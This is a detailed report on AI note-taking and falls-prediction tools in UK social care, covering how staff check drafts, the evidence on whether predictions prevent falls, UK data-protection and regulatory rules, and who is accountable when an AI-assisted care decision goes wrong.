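| Extra check | Total write-up time | Saving on four hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 minutes | 63% |
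| Read the whole transcript | 111 minutes | 54% |
| Listen to the whole recording | 125 minutes | 48% |

Even with the slowest check, the tool would save nearly half the time, so staff would have time to check its drafts. They will struggle to do so if the council has already raised caseloads on the assumption that they have 63% less administration.

Other councils have reported large time savings. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that practitioners in a 20-person pilot in children's services estimated they saved around 11 hours a week. Such estimates depend on people remembering how long the work used to take, and enthusiastic users may well exaggerate.

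Staff report benefits that a time study would not measure. A dyslexic social worker in Swindon said the tool stopped their thoughts from getting stuck and reduced their anxiety. Beam reports that everyone in the pilot wanted to keep using it. In *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article from the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), one social worker describes no longer turning on a laptop late at night. Some social workers thought the tools captured things they might have forgotten, while others worried about losing their professional judgement and their own voice in the record.

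These are good reasons to keep a tool and make checking easier. Someone who finds writing hard may also be slow to read a 5,000-word transcript, so the software should let her click on a line of the draft and hear that part of the recording. The people in Lacey's discussions also recognised that a ban may lead staff to use AI without any supervision.

### Checking the draft

Before opening the draft, the social worker can spend two minutes listing the four or five things that mattered most, including anything she saw. For Mr Doyle, her list might include the bath, the worktop and his wish to stay in his house. She then looks for each one in the draft. This is the easiest way to find an omission, and it works best on the day of the visit, while she still remembers what happened.

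Next she should check the statements that could do the most harm if wrong, such as those about falls, medicines, suicidal thoughts, abuse and anything the person refused. Each one should link to its source in the transcript, and if the transcript looks odd, she should play the recording. The links don't show what the draft left out, so she should also search the whole transcript for words such as "fell", "dizzy" and "trip". A search for "fell" would find Mr Doyle's near-fall in seconds, but it would miss a phrase like "my legs went from under me".

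Negative statements need particular care. "No falls reported" could mean that the social worker asked and the person said no, that the person described a near-fall, or that nobody raised the subject. If nobody raised it, the record should read "falls not discussed", which at least prompts the next worker to ask.

The social worker should write the analysis herself, explaining what the facts mean for the person's needs and the support they should have. She should start from the conversation and her own list rather than the AI summary. The tool can reasonably draft the factual parts, such as who lives in the house and when the carers come. Her analysis for Mr Doyle might read: "He is managing his bath by holding the sink, which may not take his weight. He wants to keep bathing alone, so an occupational therapist should look at rails first."

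A draft care plan can be accurate but useless. The Department of Health and Social Care tells care staff to review AI-assisted plans for accuracy, but a line in Mr Doyle's plan such as "encourage him to move around safely" would pass that test for almost anybody. The reviewer should also ask whether each line would help a care worker who had never met him, as "He steps out of the bath left foot first because his right knee gives way" would.

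### Marking what the software wrote

Lacey's participants asked how a record should show that AI helped draft it but the practitioner made the final judgement. Planning casework offers one model. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) explains that the Planning Inspectorate at first required labels on AI-generated content within a document, then replaced them with a short statement from the parties. Since September 2026, the statement has had to identify the relevant paragraphs and describe the checks. Anyone who uses AI to summarise consultation responses must still supply the originals.

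A council could similarly divide the record into Mr Doyle's own words, the passages that AI drafted and the social worker's analysis, with a line such as "AI drafted sections 1 to 3; I checked the statements on falls and medicines against the recording." A colleague could then see which parts nobody checked, which a box marked "reviewed" would not show. The council should also keep the first AI draft in a log, so that an auditor can compare it with the signed version.

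Keeping the transcript can help the person as well. Participants in Lacey's discussions thought fuller records might help settle disputes about what somebody had said, provided councils governed their use properly. However, an unchecked transcript would be poor evidence, especially if the software had misheard the disputed words.

### Reading it back to the person

Mr Doyle is the only other person who was there, so the social worker should go through the main points with him before she signs. If she asks, "I've written that you haven't had any falls. Is that right?", he has a chance to mention the bath again. She should also ask what she has left out, because checking what she has written may not reveal what is missing. Ten minutes on the phone may be enough, but someone with poor hearing or dementia may need a visit, perhaps with a relative who knows them well.

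This check has limits, because some people will agree with anything an official reads to them and others will hide a fall. The social worker can also use the conversation to learn what the person and their family think of the tool. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026) divides attitudes into four types, from enthusiasts to the resistant, so the social worker should not assume that the person and their family are happy with it.

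### Sampling for omissions

Individual checks will miss some problems. Participants in Lacey's discussions wanted councils to monitor transcripts and summaries for accuracy, critical omissions and disrespectful language, but were unsure how much auditing was enough.

An auditor who starts by reading the signed assessment is likely to miss the same details the social worker missed. She should listen to the recording first, list the facts that matter for the person's care, and then check whether the assessment includes them. Listening to twenty 35-minute recordings would take nearly 12 hours. If one assessment in ten omits something important, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Even if she finds none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, so a clean sample does not justify ending the audits.

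The sample should include people with strong accents, people who speak through an interpreter and people whose speech is hard to follow, because an average could hide poor results for any of them. Bias between men and women needs a different test, because the auditor has nothing to compare one person's record with. Rickman has published the code for the experiment. A council or supplier could use the same method on fictional assessments, changing "Mr" to "Mrs" and counting how often the summary leaves out a fall recorded in the assessment.

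## Whether prediction with staff review prevents falls

Careful reviews and accurate records take a lot of staff time, which is justified only if people benefit. For a falls tool, that depends on whether the predictions are accurate, whether staff respond usefully, and whether fewer people then fall. A model could identify most of the people who will fall and still not prevent falls, because staff may not have time to visit them or may find that nothing they do helps.

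### The most that flags can prevent

A short calculation puts a rough limit on what a falls tool can achieve:

share of falls avoided = *r* × *u* × *e*

Here *r* is the model's recall, *u* is the share of correctly flagged people whom staff help in time, and *e* is the share of those people's falls that the help prevents.

Cera's model has a published recall of 61%. If staff act on every flag and prevent a quarter of the falls that flagged people would have had, they avoid 0.61 × 0.25, or about 15%, of all falls. In the agency with 1,000 clients, that is four or five of the 30 people who would have fallen that week.

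| Share of flagged falls that the help prevents | All falls avoided if staff act on every flag | If they act on half |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 15% | 8% |
| 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% | 15% |

A better model can prevent more falls, but only up to a limit set by how well the help works. If the help prevents a quarter of falls among people who receive it, even a model that flagged everyone who was going to fall could prevent no more than a quarter of all falls. An agency could achieve the same by giving the help to all its clients, so a model can at best get similar results with fewer reviews.

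Few kinds of help have been shown to prevent even a quarter of falls. *Digital Health Interventions for Falls Prevention in Older People* (Delbaere, Ambrens and colleagues, 2026) describes a balance exercise app that reduced falls by 16% over two years and a stepping game that reduced them by 26% over one year. Strength and balance take months to build, so neither would do much to prevent a fall predicted for next week.

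The calculation can also understate the benefit. If a review leads a GP to stop someone's sedative, that may prevent falls in later weeks when the model doesn't flag them.

### Cera's and Norfolk's results

Cera ran pilots in July and September 2023 with 800 and 2,254 people. LBC's *Use of AI software that predicts falls and illnesses* (2025), a Press Association report, gives a 20% reduction in falls "according to Cera", but describes no comparison group. With 61% recall, staff would have to prevent about a third of the flagged falls to achieve a 20% reduction, even if they acted on every flag. If the newer version had 90% recall, preventing 22% of them would be enough. The report's examples of help include making sure that clients have had enough to drink, that walking aids are in place and that the way to the toilet is clear. These steps are sensible, but nobody appears to have published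 evidence that they prevent a third of falls.

NHS England credits Cera's tool with preventing as many as 2,000 falls and hospital admissions a day. This figure may be a forecast presented as a result, because LBC reports that Cera hoped to prevent up to 250,000 falls and 500,000 admissions a year, or about 2,050 a day in total.

The figure of 2,000 falls and admissions prevented a day is also hard to reconcile with the tool's 2 million home visits a month. If each client had one visit a day, that would be about 66,000 people, and the tool would have to prevent a fall or an admission for each of them about once a month. Even in Cera's small pilot, which had 11 falls per 100 people a week, the average client fell only about once every nine weeks. And with 5,000 alerts a day, two in every five would have had to prevent a fall or an admission.

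NHS England says the tool reduces hospitalisations by up to 70%, but gives no study design or comparison group. "Up to" normally means the best result rather than the average. To reduce all admissions by 70%, the software would have to flag at least 70% of the people who would otherwise be admitted. If it flagged exactly 70%, staff would have to keep all of them out of hospital.

In Norfolk, the fracture rate among people who received help fell from 4.2% to 0.5%, according to the Local Government Association. This 88% drop is far larger than the reduction in falls from either exercise programme. The association doesn't give the number of people or the length of the two periods it compares. In a group of 200, the change would be from about eight people with fractures to one. If the first period was a year and the second only three months, much of the drop would be due to the shorter time in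 which fractures could occur.

Norfolk also reports savings of up to £175 a week for each person who received help, compared with those who did not. People who accept an exercise class may be fitter or more determined than people who refuse, and would probably have cost less anyway.

### When flags don't lead to better care

Some tools fall short of expectations before anyone measures their effect on falls. BRACE, a research centre that includes the University of Birmingham and RAND Europe, studied home sensors that councils and providers had piloted in England. The sensors recorded when people used the kettle, flushed the toilet, got out of bed or opened the door, and AI flagged significant changes in their routines. According to the University of Birmingham's *Research sets out improved process for using AI technology in social care*, problems with decision making and implementation kept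 the sensors from improving care as much as people had expected. The study examined how organisations chose and introduced the sensors, so it can't show whether the flags were right.

Reducing risk factors doesn't guarantee fewer falls. *Evaluating the PM ACTIVAS Nurse-Led Preventive Care Model for Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports a randomised trial with 220 people aged 65 to 80. Nurses reduced the participants' risk factors and helped them recognise hazards at home, but the number of falls over 12 months did not drop significantly. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

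### Sensors in Dorset care homes

The most striking UK results come from sensors that detect events as they happen. In Dorset, six care homes installed motion and sound sensors that alert night staff when a resident coughs, calls out, becomes restless or gets out of bed. BCP Council's *Acoustic monitoring in care homes pilot shows reduction* (2026) compares the homes before and after installation. Total falls dropped by 49.2%, unwitnessed bedroom falls by 58.2% and transfers to hospital by 79.3%.

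The 49.2% figure combines all six homes. According to the supplier, Ally Cares, five had positive outcomes, but total falls rose in the sixth. The local NHS and councils ran the programme and made the comparison. They adjusted for reporting periods of different lengths but had no comparison group of similar homes without sensors. The councils originally sought between nine and 22 homes, according to the BBC's *Care homes offered AI to monitor residents*.

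This was mainly a test of alarms, which can bring a care worker to a resident who is getting up, before she falls. If the sensors did halve falls, that would be a good reason to consider buying them, but it would be little evidence of whether a monthly prediction helps.

A larger scheme in Lancashire and South Cumbria installed around 800 AI ceiling lights in 79 care homes. The lights detect a fall, speak to the resident and, if they need help, send staff a message with an image of what happened. Lancaster University's *Lancashire and South Cumbria Care home falls cut by a third* reports that falls dropped by 32% and staff reached people in an average of three minutes instead of 11. A message sent after a fall can't prevent it, but staff used the images to make rooms safer. The university's evaluation was independent of the supplier, though its announcement describes no comparison group.

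Randomised trials of monitoring have had mixed results. In *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*, 20% of 104 nursing home residents with automated monitoring had a serious fall within a year, compared with 33% of 109 residents without it. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) asked 18 Australian hospital wards to use fewer bed and chair alarms, or none. Using fewer alarms did not make falls unacceptably more common, although the result only just met the researchers' standard. They could not tell whether stopping alarms altogether was safe.

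### Why falls can seem to drop

Falls often become less frequent after a bad spell even if staff change nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose many homes each average ten falls a quarter. By chance, about one in seven will have 14 or more in any one quarter, and those homes will average about 15. If a council gives sensors to those homes, they will probably average about ten falls the next quarter, a drop of about a third, even if the sensors have no effect.

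The Lancashire scheme gave priority to homes at greatest risk, so regression to the mean could explain some of its 32% drop. It would explain less if those homes had had high rates for years because their residents were frailer. The same thing happens with individuals. A woman whose score rises during a chest infection will probably be steadier a month later, whether or not the software flags her.

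Reporting the best home exaggerates the effect further. The Care Home Environment's *Award-winning North London project sees falls cut by 87 per cent* describes reductions of "up to" 87% in night-time falls across ten homes with Ally Cares' sensors. If ten homes each averaged ten falls a quarter and nothing changed, the home with the largest drop would typically see falls decrease by about half from one quarter to the next by chance.

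Changes in recording can have a similar effect. Suppose a home records 50 falls, including ten in which staff lowered the resident to the floor. If training for the new system teaches staff to leave those ten out, recorded falls drop by 20% although nobody is safer. Sensors can also make a real improvement look like a failure. Suppose a home has 50 falls but staff notice only 35. If sensors reduce the true number to 40 and detect all of them, recorded falls rise from 35 to 40.

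Either could have happened in Dorset. Ally Cares reports that homes there had defined and recorded falls in different ways before the pilot, and that the number of residents identified as high-risk rose by 29.6% during it. The programme's organisers took the rise as a sign that staff had got better at identifying risk. That may be so, but it also means recording changed while they were measuring the results.

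### Trials that gave staff a prediction

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned UK care homes or home care clients to receive AI falls predictions or not. The closest test took place in a public hospital near Seoul. *Clinical Impact of an Analytic Tool for Predicting the Fall Risk* (Cho, Jin and colleagues, 2021) compared six units where nurses received a new prediction for each patient every morning with six that used an existing checklist. The software also alerted nurses to at-risk patients and suggested measures for each patient's risk factors. Nurses could override the prediction.

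When six units introduced the tool, their falls dropped by 29.7%. Falls also dropped by 16.6% in the units without it, though that smaller drop could have been chance. Neither group kept improving afterwards. Without the comparison group, the tool would have appeared to cause the whole 29.7% drop.

In units with the tool, the average rate dropped from 1.92 falls per 1,000 patient-days before it was introduced to 1.79 afterwards, while in units without it the rate rose from 1.95 to 2.11. Nurses who had the tool also gave more help aimed at patients' particular risks over time. These results are mildly encouraging, but the researchers did not assign units at random, and patients in the units without the tool were older and twice as likely to have fallen before.

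A later study at another Seoul hospital, *Evaluation of an approach to clinical decision support for preventing inpatient falls* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2023), followed six units before and after nurses received predictions and tailored advice, with no separate comparison group. Falls went from 2.05 to 1.88 per 1,000 hospital days, a small change that could be chance. Injuries dropped significantly, from 0.68 to 0.45 per 1,000 hospital days. But the paper also lists 77 injuries in 147,805 days before and 52 in 115,679 days after, which gives a much smaller drop, from 0.52 to 0.45. All six units had started with above-average fall rates, so some of the change could be regression to the mean.

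Older trials tested scores that staff worked out themselves. In *Comparison of a fall risk assessment tool with nurses’ judgement alone*, Meyer, Köpke and colleagues (2009) randomly split 58 German nursing homes, with 1,125 residents, into two groups. Staff in half the homes calculated a risk score every month as well as using their own judgement. Over about a year, 52% of their residents fell, compared with 53% in the homes that used judgement alone. The scoring took around 475 hours of nursing time.

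Falls were no more frequent in Australian hospitals that stopped scoring patients' fall risk than in those that continued. In *Divesting from a Scored Hospital Fall Risk Assessment Tool (FRAT)*, Morris, Haines and colleagues randomly chose five of ten hospitals to stop using the score but keep a checklist of possible preventive measures. Over three months, those five had 3.11 falls per 1,000 bed days, compared with 3.84 in the hospitals that kept the score.

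The two trials don't rule out a benefit from AI, since an AI model may rank people better than these scores and takes less staff time, but they make it unwise to assume one. In a trial described in *Effects of a clinical decision support system and patient portal*, clinicians see a patient's predicted risk together with advice on which medicines to reduce. The trial should add useful evidence, but Delbaere and colleagues found no results from it as of October 2026. If falls drop, the cause may be the medicines advice rather than the prediction.

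### Separating the prediction from the attention

A care home could have fewer falls after buying a prediction tool even if the tool's scores were random. Homes that buy one usually also train staff, appoint a reviewer and talk about falls more often, and that attention may itself prevent falls. *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals*, a review of 43 studies led by Morris, found that educating patients and staff reduced the odds of falling by 38%. *Evaluation of a Patient-Centered Fall-Prevention Tool Kit to Reduce Falls and Injuries* (Dykes, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reported 15% fewer falls after American hospitals introduced a toolkit that involved patients and their families.

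To separate the two effects, a trial could divide care homes by lot into three groups:

- **Usual care:** staff carry on with their existing reviews.
- **Extra reviews:** staff have ten more hours a week for reviews and choose people by recent falls, new medicines and their own judgement.
- **Extra reviews with predictions:** staff have the same ten hours and the same training, but the software chooses the people.

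If falls drop equally in both groups with extra reviews, the extra attention caused the drop. The prediction prevented additional falls if the drop is larger in the group where the software chooses whom staff review.

The trial should count falls among all residents, including those without flags, and use one definition throughout. People who don't know which group a home is in should search the daily notes for unreported falls. They should also record how much residents walk and what restrictions they live under, because a home could reduce falls by keeping residents in their chairs.

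Such a trial would have to be large. Meyer and colleagues' trial had 58 homes, and its result was still compatible with the score raising or lowering the share of residents who fell by about nine or ten percentage points. If half of residents normally fall in a year, a tool that reduced that share by 15% would lower it by only about eight points, which a trial of that size could miss.

Nobody yet knows whether the predictions help, so a trial could reasonably withhold them from some residents, as every resident would still get the usual reviews. Some managers may still object because those residents might fall. A council that can't supply every home at once could draw lots to decide which homes go first. If 12 homes had joined in Dorset, six could have had sensors first while the other six provided a comparison.

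The council would have to settle this before the rollout starts. *An opportunistic evaluation of a routine service improvement project to reduce falls* describes a hospital project in Coventry. Researchers had planned to compare wards as each joined in turn, but the hospital introduced the changes faster than expected, so they had to rely on trends in routine data.

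## What UK rules require and who is answerable

No UK law requires a care provider to wait for such a trial before using a falls-prediction tool, and the UK has no general AI law. Data protection law limits the decisions that software can make alone, care regulations cover safety and record-keeping, and medical device law applies to some products. Data protection law comes closest to requiring that software suggests and staff decide, but it covers only decisions with serious effects.

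### Decisions taken by software alone

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, limit automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 with these articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, explains that they apply only when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement.

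A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant effect. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 that covers the police and other law enforcement bodies, counts only adverse effects. Article 22A has no such limit, so a supplier can't avoid it by arguing that a bed sensor benefits Mrs Pryce, the care home resident in the earlier example whose new sedative made her unsteady. The instruction "Assist with all transfers" is probably significant because it affects her every time she stands up, whereas a reminder to offer her a blanket probably isn't. No court appears to have ruled on a care plan.

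The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. The ICO's *What is ADM*, part of the data protection regulator's draft guidance, gives an example from insurance, where a risk score is profiling and setting someone's premium from it without meaningful human involvement is an automated decision. By the same reasoning, Mrs Pryce's falls score is profiling, and adding a sensor to her care plan because of the score is an automated decision unless somebody has properly considered it.

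Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. They do not appear to have made any for social care.

### The stricter rule for health data

The 2025 Act made automated decisions easier for most personal data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Care providers gain little from this, because Article 22B keeps the prohibition for significant decisions that rely even partly on health data. A falls model nearly always uses health data, such as medicines and diagnoses.

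There are two exceptions. The first applies when the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision. The second applies when the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law, and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law.

Providers normally keep health records under a different rule, which allows processing that is necessary for health or social care. Article 22B doesn't list that rule as an exception. So a care home can lawfully hold Mrs Pryce's medicines record and let software calculate a score from it, but that doesn't entitle the home to let the software change her care plan. The public interest exception would also be hard to use, because a member of staff could make the same decision the next morning.

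Consent is more promising, but it has to be specific and freely given. It was the most prominent theme in the discussions that Lacey summarises for the Social Care Institute for Excellence. Participants doubted that consent was always meaningful when people relied on a service or were unsure what the AI was doing. A resident who lacks the capacity to understand the arrangement can't consent herself. A narrow advance agreement, like the one suggested earlier for Mrs Pryce's bed sensor, could probably qualify if staff explained which records the software would use and she could refuse without losing any care.

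Even when an exception applies, Article 22C requires the provider to tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, ask for a human to step in, and contest it. These safeguards mostly help after the decision has been made, when staff may already have followed the new entry for days.

### One change made in three ways

The table shows how these rules apply to the same two additions to Mrs Pryce's plan, a bed sensor and "assist with all transfers", assuming that both additions are significant and that she has not given explicit consent.

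| How the change happens | Human involvement | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes it at six in the evening | None | Unlawful unless the public interest exception applies |
| The manager approves it in two seconds | In name only, unless she had already looked into it | Probably the same as if software had acted alone |
| A senior care worker checks the record, talks to Mrs Pryce and decides | Meaningful | Outside the restrictions on automated decisions |

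The articles set no minimum time for a review. But at 250 words a minute, a manager can read about eight words in two seconds, which is barely enough for the proposal and leaves no time for the reasons or the medicines record. Two seconds could be enough if she had already spent ten minutes with Mrs Pryce that afternoon and opened the screen only to record her decision. Both cases would look the same in a log of click times, so the provider also needs her reason.

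Even after a proper review, the rest of data protection law still applies. The provider must explain how it uses people's data and keep the data accurate. If the risk to people is likely to be high, it must also write a data protection impact assessment before it starts, setting out what could go wrong for them and how it will reduce the risk. Mrs Pryce can ask for a copy of her score and have a wrong medicines record corrected.

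A home that reviews only the residents flagged by software may be making automated decisions about everyone else, because software alone determines who goes without a review. Whether skipping a resident's review is significant depends on what the review would have led to. Giving every resident a routine review avoids the problem.

The score itself may also count as a decision. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency had made an automated decision by producing a score that lenders relied on heavily. UK courts don't have to follow that ruling, but they may consider it. A supplier whose customers treat its scores as final could face the same argument.

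### Guidance that is still in draft

The ICO has not yet settled how it will interpret these articles. It consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The draft's chapter *Automated decision-making, including profiling* has a new section on the safeguards. On 27 November, Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft, under which human approval or oversight must be "active and meaningful".

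More detail would help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft, cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Another law firm, Burges Salmon, expected the code later in the year (*Automated decision-making*, 2026). Providers designing their reviews now will therefore probably need to adjust them.

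### What the CQC expects

Data protection law deals mainly with how decisions are made, whereas the CQC also looks at whether the care is safe. The CQC's statement on AI, updated on 21 May 2026, goes further than the principle that AI can "enhance, but not replace human decision making". Providers must also continuously monitor and evaluate AI outputs, give people suitable information about AI's part in their care, and offer a non-digital route to care where someone needs one.

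The CQC doesn't assess or approve particular technologies, so no supplier can truthfully call its falls tool "CQC approved". Using or avoiding AI doesn't earn a provider a particular rating. Inspectors apply existing care regulations, two of which matter most for a falls tool.

Regulation 12, on safe care and treatment, requires a provider to assess risks to people's health and safety and do all that is reasonably practicable to reduce them. The provider must also ensure that staff are competent and equipment is safe. A home could breach this regulation by following the software's wrong suggestion without checking it, or by leaving a valid warning unread for a fortnight. If a breach causes avoidable harm, or exposes someone to a significant risk of it, the CQC can prosecute.

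Regulation 17, on good governance, requires systems for monitoring quality and risk, and an accurate and complete record of each person's care and the decisions about it. If software rewrites a falls entry overnight, the home may be unable to show an inspector who made the decision or why.

The statement sets no standard for how many outputs a provider should check or how many flags one reviewer can handle. The CQC recognises that human oversight can add to staff workload and that accountability can be unclear when something goes wrong. It published draft assessment frameworks for each sector in March 2026 and may write AI guidance for different kinds of provider. In October, *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reported a charity's call for more support for providers to use AI safely.

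### Government guidance in England

On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education and the health department published guidance aimed mainly at councils, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide social care. The departments describe it as a foundation for later resources, and it comes with a quick guide for practitioners. The guidance is non-statutory, so ignoring it doesn't in itself break the law. The Care Act's statutory guidance carries more weight, since councils need a good reason to depart from it. A court or ombudsman could still treat the new guidance as evidence of good practice.

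The Department of Health and Social Care says the guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that the guidance keeps professional judgement central and that organisations "must take responsibility" for governing the use of AI. Her second point is useful to social workers whose councils have bought a tool and left them to work out how to check it.

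The government's announcement gives examples such as transcribing and summarising notes, translating, searching case histories and identifying gaps in support, but not predicting falls. Peterborough council staff developed an assistant, Hey Geraldine, that answers colleagues' questions using an experienced occupational therapist's knowledge. If such an assistant gives a wrong answer, at least a member of staff sees it before it can affect anyone's care.

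The Department of Health and Social Care's September guidance for providers describes sensors that analyse patterns to predict a critical situation, and says the AI can "think independently". It says the resulting alerts allow "changes in care and support to be activated immediately", but doesn't specify who activates them. A hurried reader could take this wording as permission for software to change someone's care. The guidance requires staff to review AI-assisted care plans, and it would be safer to apply that rule to changes prompted by sensors too.

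### When falls software is a medical device

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply in Great Britain, medical purposes include the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring and treatment of disease. For injuries, they include diagnosis, monitoring and treatment but not prevention. A broken hip is an injury, so a supplier could argue that a tool that only ranks residents by their chance of falling is not a device. That argument is weaker if the tool claims to detect the infection or low blood pressure behind the risk, or recommends changing a medicine.

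A supplier's instructions and advertising count as evidence of what it intends its product to do, so a company that promises customers early detection of illness will struggle to convince the medicines regulator, the MHRA, that its product only organises care notes.

The manufacturer of a device must register it, show that it is safe and performs as intended, and report serious incidents. In Great Britain, much stand-alone software is in the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers check their own compliance. Northern Ireland follows EU device rules, which list predicting disease as a medical purpose and put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a higher class. The same tool could therefore face stricter checks in Northern Ireland than in Great Britain.

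The rules in Great Britain are likely to change. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, and on 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations. According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the MHRA will consult by spring 2027 on which AI products count as devices and which risk class they belong in. Ministers will then change the definitions through secondary legislation.

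The commission also wants closer monitoring of products once they are in use. This would suit falls tools, whose accuracy can change after release. The MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on managing post-release updates. A government working group will clarify how manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility. But the commission's remit was healthcare, so little of this may fit the work of a care home without nurses.

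Until then, a provider can ask its supplier to state in writing whether the tool is a device and why. Even if the tool is a device, the provider has to decide whether its own staff can use it safely.

### Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland

The data protection rules are the same throughout the UK, but the CQC's statement and the government's social care guidance apply only to England.

Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales* sensibly leaves final decisions to staff. It also claims that AI gets better by continually learning, but many models stay the same until the supplier updates them, and an update can make them worse. In a Social Care Wales training video, a care worker called Morgan asks AI for gentle activities, checks that each is fair to the people she supports, tells them that she used AI and "owns the final result".

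In Scotland, the SSSC, which registers social care staff, adapted the Welsh advice in its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026). It says staff should check AI recommendations before acting on them, never use AI as their only source of information, and report problems to their manager straight away. It also advises them to get consent from the people they support before using AI in their care. The SSSC tells staff that they, not AI, are responsible for their decisions.

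Northern Ireland appears to have no equivalent guidance on AI for care staff, though its usual registration and inspection rules still apply.

### Standards for social workers

Social workers are personally accountable to a professional regulator as well as to their employer. Social Work England's professional standards hold them accountable for their decisions and require them to record how they reached those decisions. Recording only that the software recommended a decision would not meet that requirement. The regulator's 2025 report, *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice*, concludes that AI is not yet reliable at predicting risk or making decisions in children's and adults' services.

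The British Association of Social Workers, a professional body that cannot strike anyone off, has also published practice guidance on AI. According to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, the guidance is for practitioners who know little about AI but may come across it even if their employer hasn't introduced it.

A Family Court case in 2026 tested a social worker's claim that she had properly checked what AI wrote. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes *Cornwall Council v M and F*, in which an independent social worker wrote expert reports about three children. She told the court that she had used Microsoft Copilot to organise information and help with drafting, had verified everything and took full professional responsibility. She later said in evidence that Copilot had generated one entire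 report from her notes.

Two of the reports also contained Copilot's comments on its own wording, including a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. The court saw the comments as a sign of inadequate oversight. It could place no significant weight on her evidence, partly because the evidence also lacked rigour and clarity. It accepted that using AI for transcription or spelling carries little risk.

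The ruling is about evidence in court, so it doesn't set a standard for everyday care records, but a council defending an assessment could face the same questions about who wrote it. The law firm also mentions *Abbott v MOD*, in which the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could examine how the tool had reached its results. A falls score that the supplier can't explain would be similarly poor support for restricting someone.

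### Who answers for one wrong decision

Suppose the council has arranged Mrs Pryce's place at a care home. Her medicines list there is out of date, so the software has no record of her sedative. It proposes "assist with all transfers". The registered manager approves this in two seconds, along with 29 other proposals, and nobody looks for the cause of the risk. A week later, Mrs Pryce gets tired of waiting for help at three in the morning, gets up alone and breaks her hip.

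| Who | What they controlled | How they may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Care worker | Whether to follow the plan and report that Mrs Pryce was drowsy | To her employer and, outside England, to her professional register |
| Registered manager | Whether to read the proposal | To her employer and the CQC |
| Provider | The choice of tool, the threshold, the medicines list and the manager's workload | To Mrs Pryce, the CQC, the ICO and the courts |
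| Council | The contract with the home and its checks on the service | To Mrs Pryce, the ombudsman and the courts |
| Supplier | The model, the screen and the warning about missing data | To the provider under their contract, and in some cases to the ICO, the MHRA or the courts |

A care worker can normally rely on the care plan, but she must not follow an obviously dangerous instruction, and she must report it if someone is drowsy every morning. In England, the registered manager shares the provider's legal responsibility for meeting the care regulations, so her approval matters even though the provider set her workload.

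The provider is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work. It also decides why and how the home uses residents' data, which makes it responsible for any unlawful automated decision. If Mrs Pryce suffers damage from such a decision, she can claim compensation under data protection law.

The council is still answerable because it arranged the care. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints in England for free, treats the home's actions as the council's own. If Mrs Pryce arranged and paid for her own care, she could complain to the ombudsman about the home directly, but the council would be responsible for much less.

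The supplier is the hardest to hold responsible. Its contract with the provider may limit its liability, and Mrs Pryce has no contract with it. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone injured by a defective product can claim against its producer without proving that the producer was careless, but it is unclear whether software supplied online counts as a product. The supplier could still be at fault under data protection law if it used Mrs Pryce's data in ways that the home had not authorised.

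Mrs Pryce may also find it hard to prove that the missed review caused her fall. Suppose a proper review would have got the sedative stopped, cutting the chance of a fall that month from 40% to 25%. Among 100 people like her, 40 would fall without the review and 25 with it, so the review would prevent 15 of the 40 falls, or 37.5%. In a negligence claim, she has to show that the review would more likely than not have prevented her fall, and on those averages she would fail. Evidence about that night, such as how long she waited after ringing the bell, could still decide the case in her favour.

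### The moral crumple zone

An investigator who opens the log after the fall will find the manager's name beside the approval, and could easily look no further. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, although she had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

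One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took much of the blame. A manager who sees no warning beside Mrs Pryce's medicines may similarly assume that the list is complete, when the lack of a warning means only that the software has received nothing new from the pharmacy.

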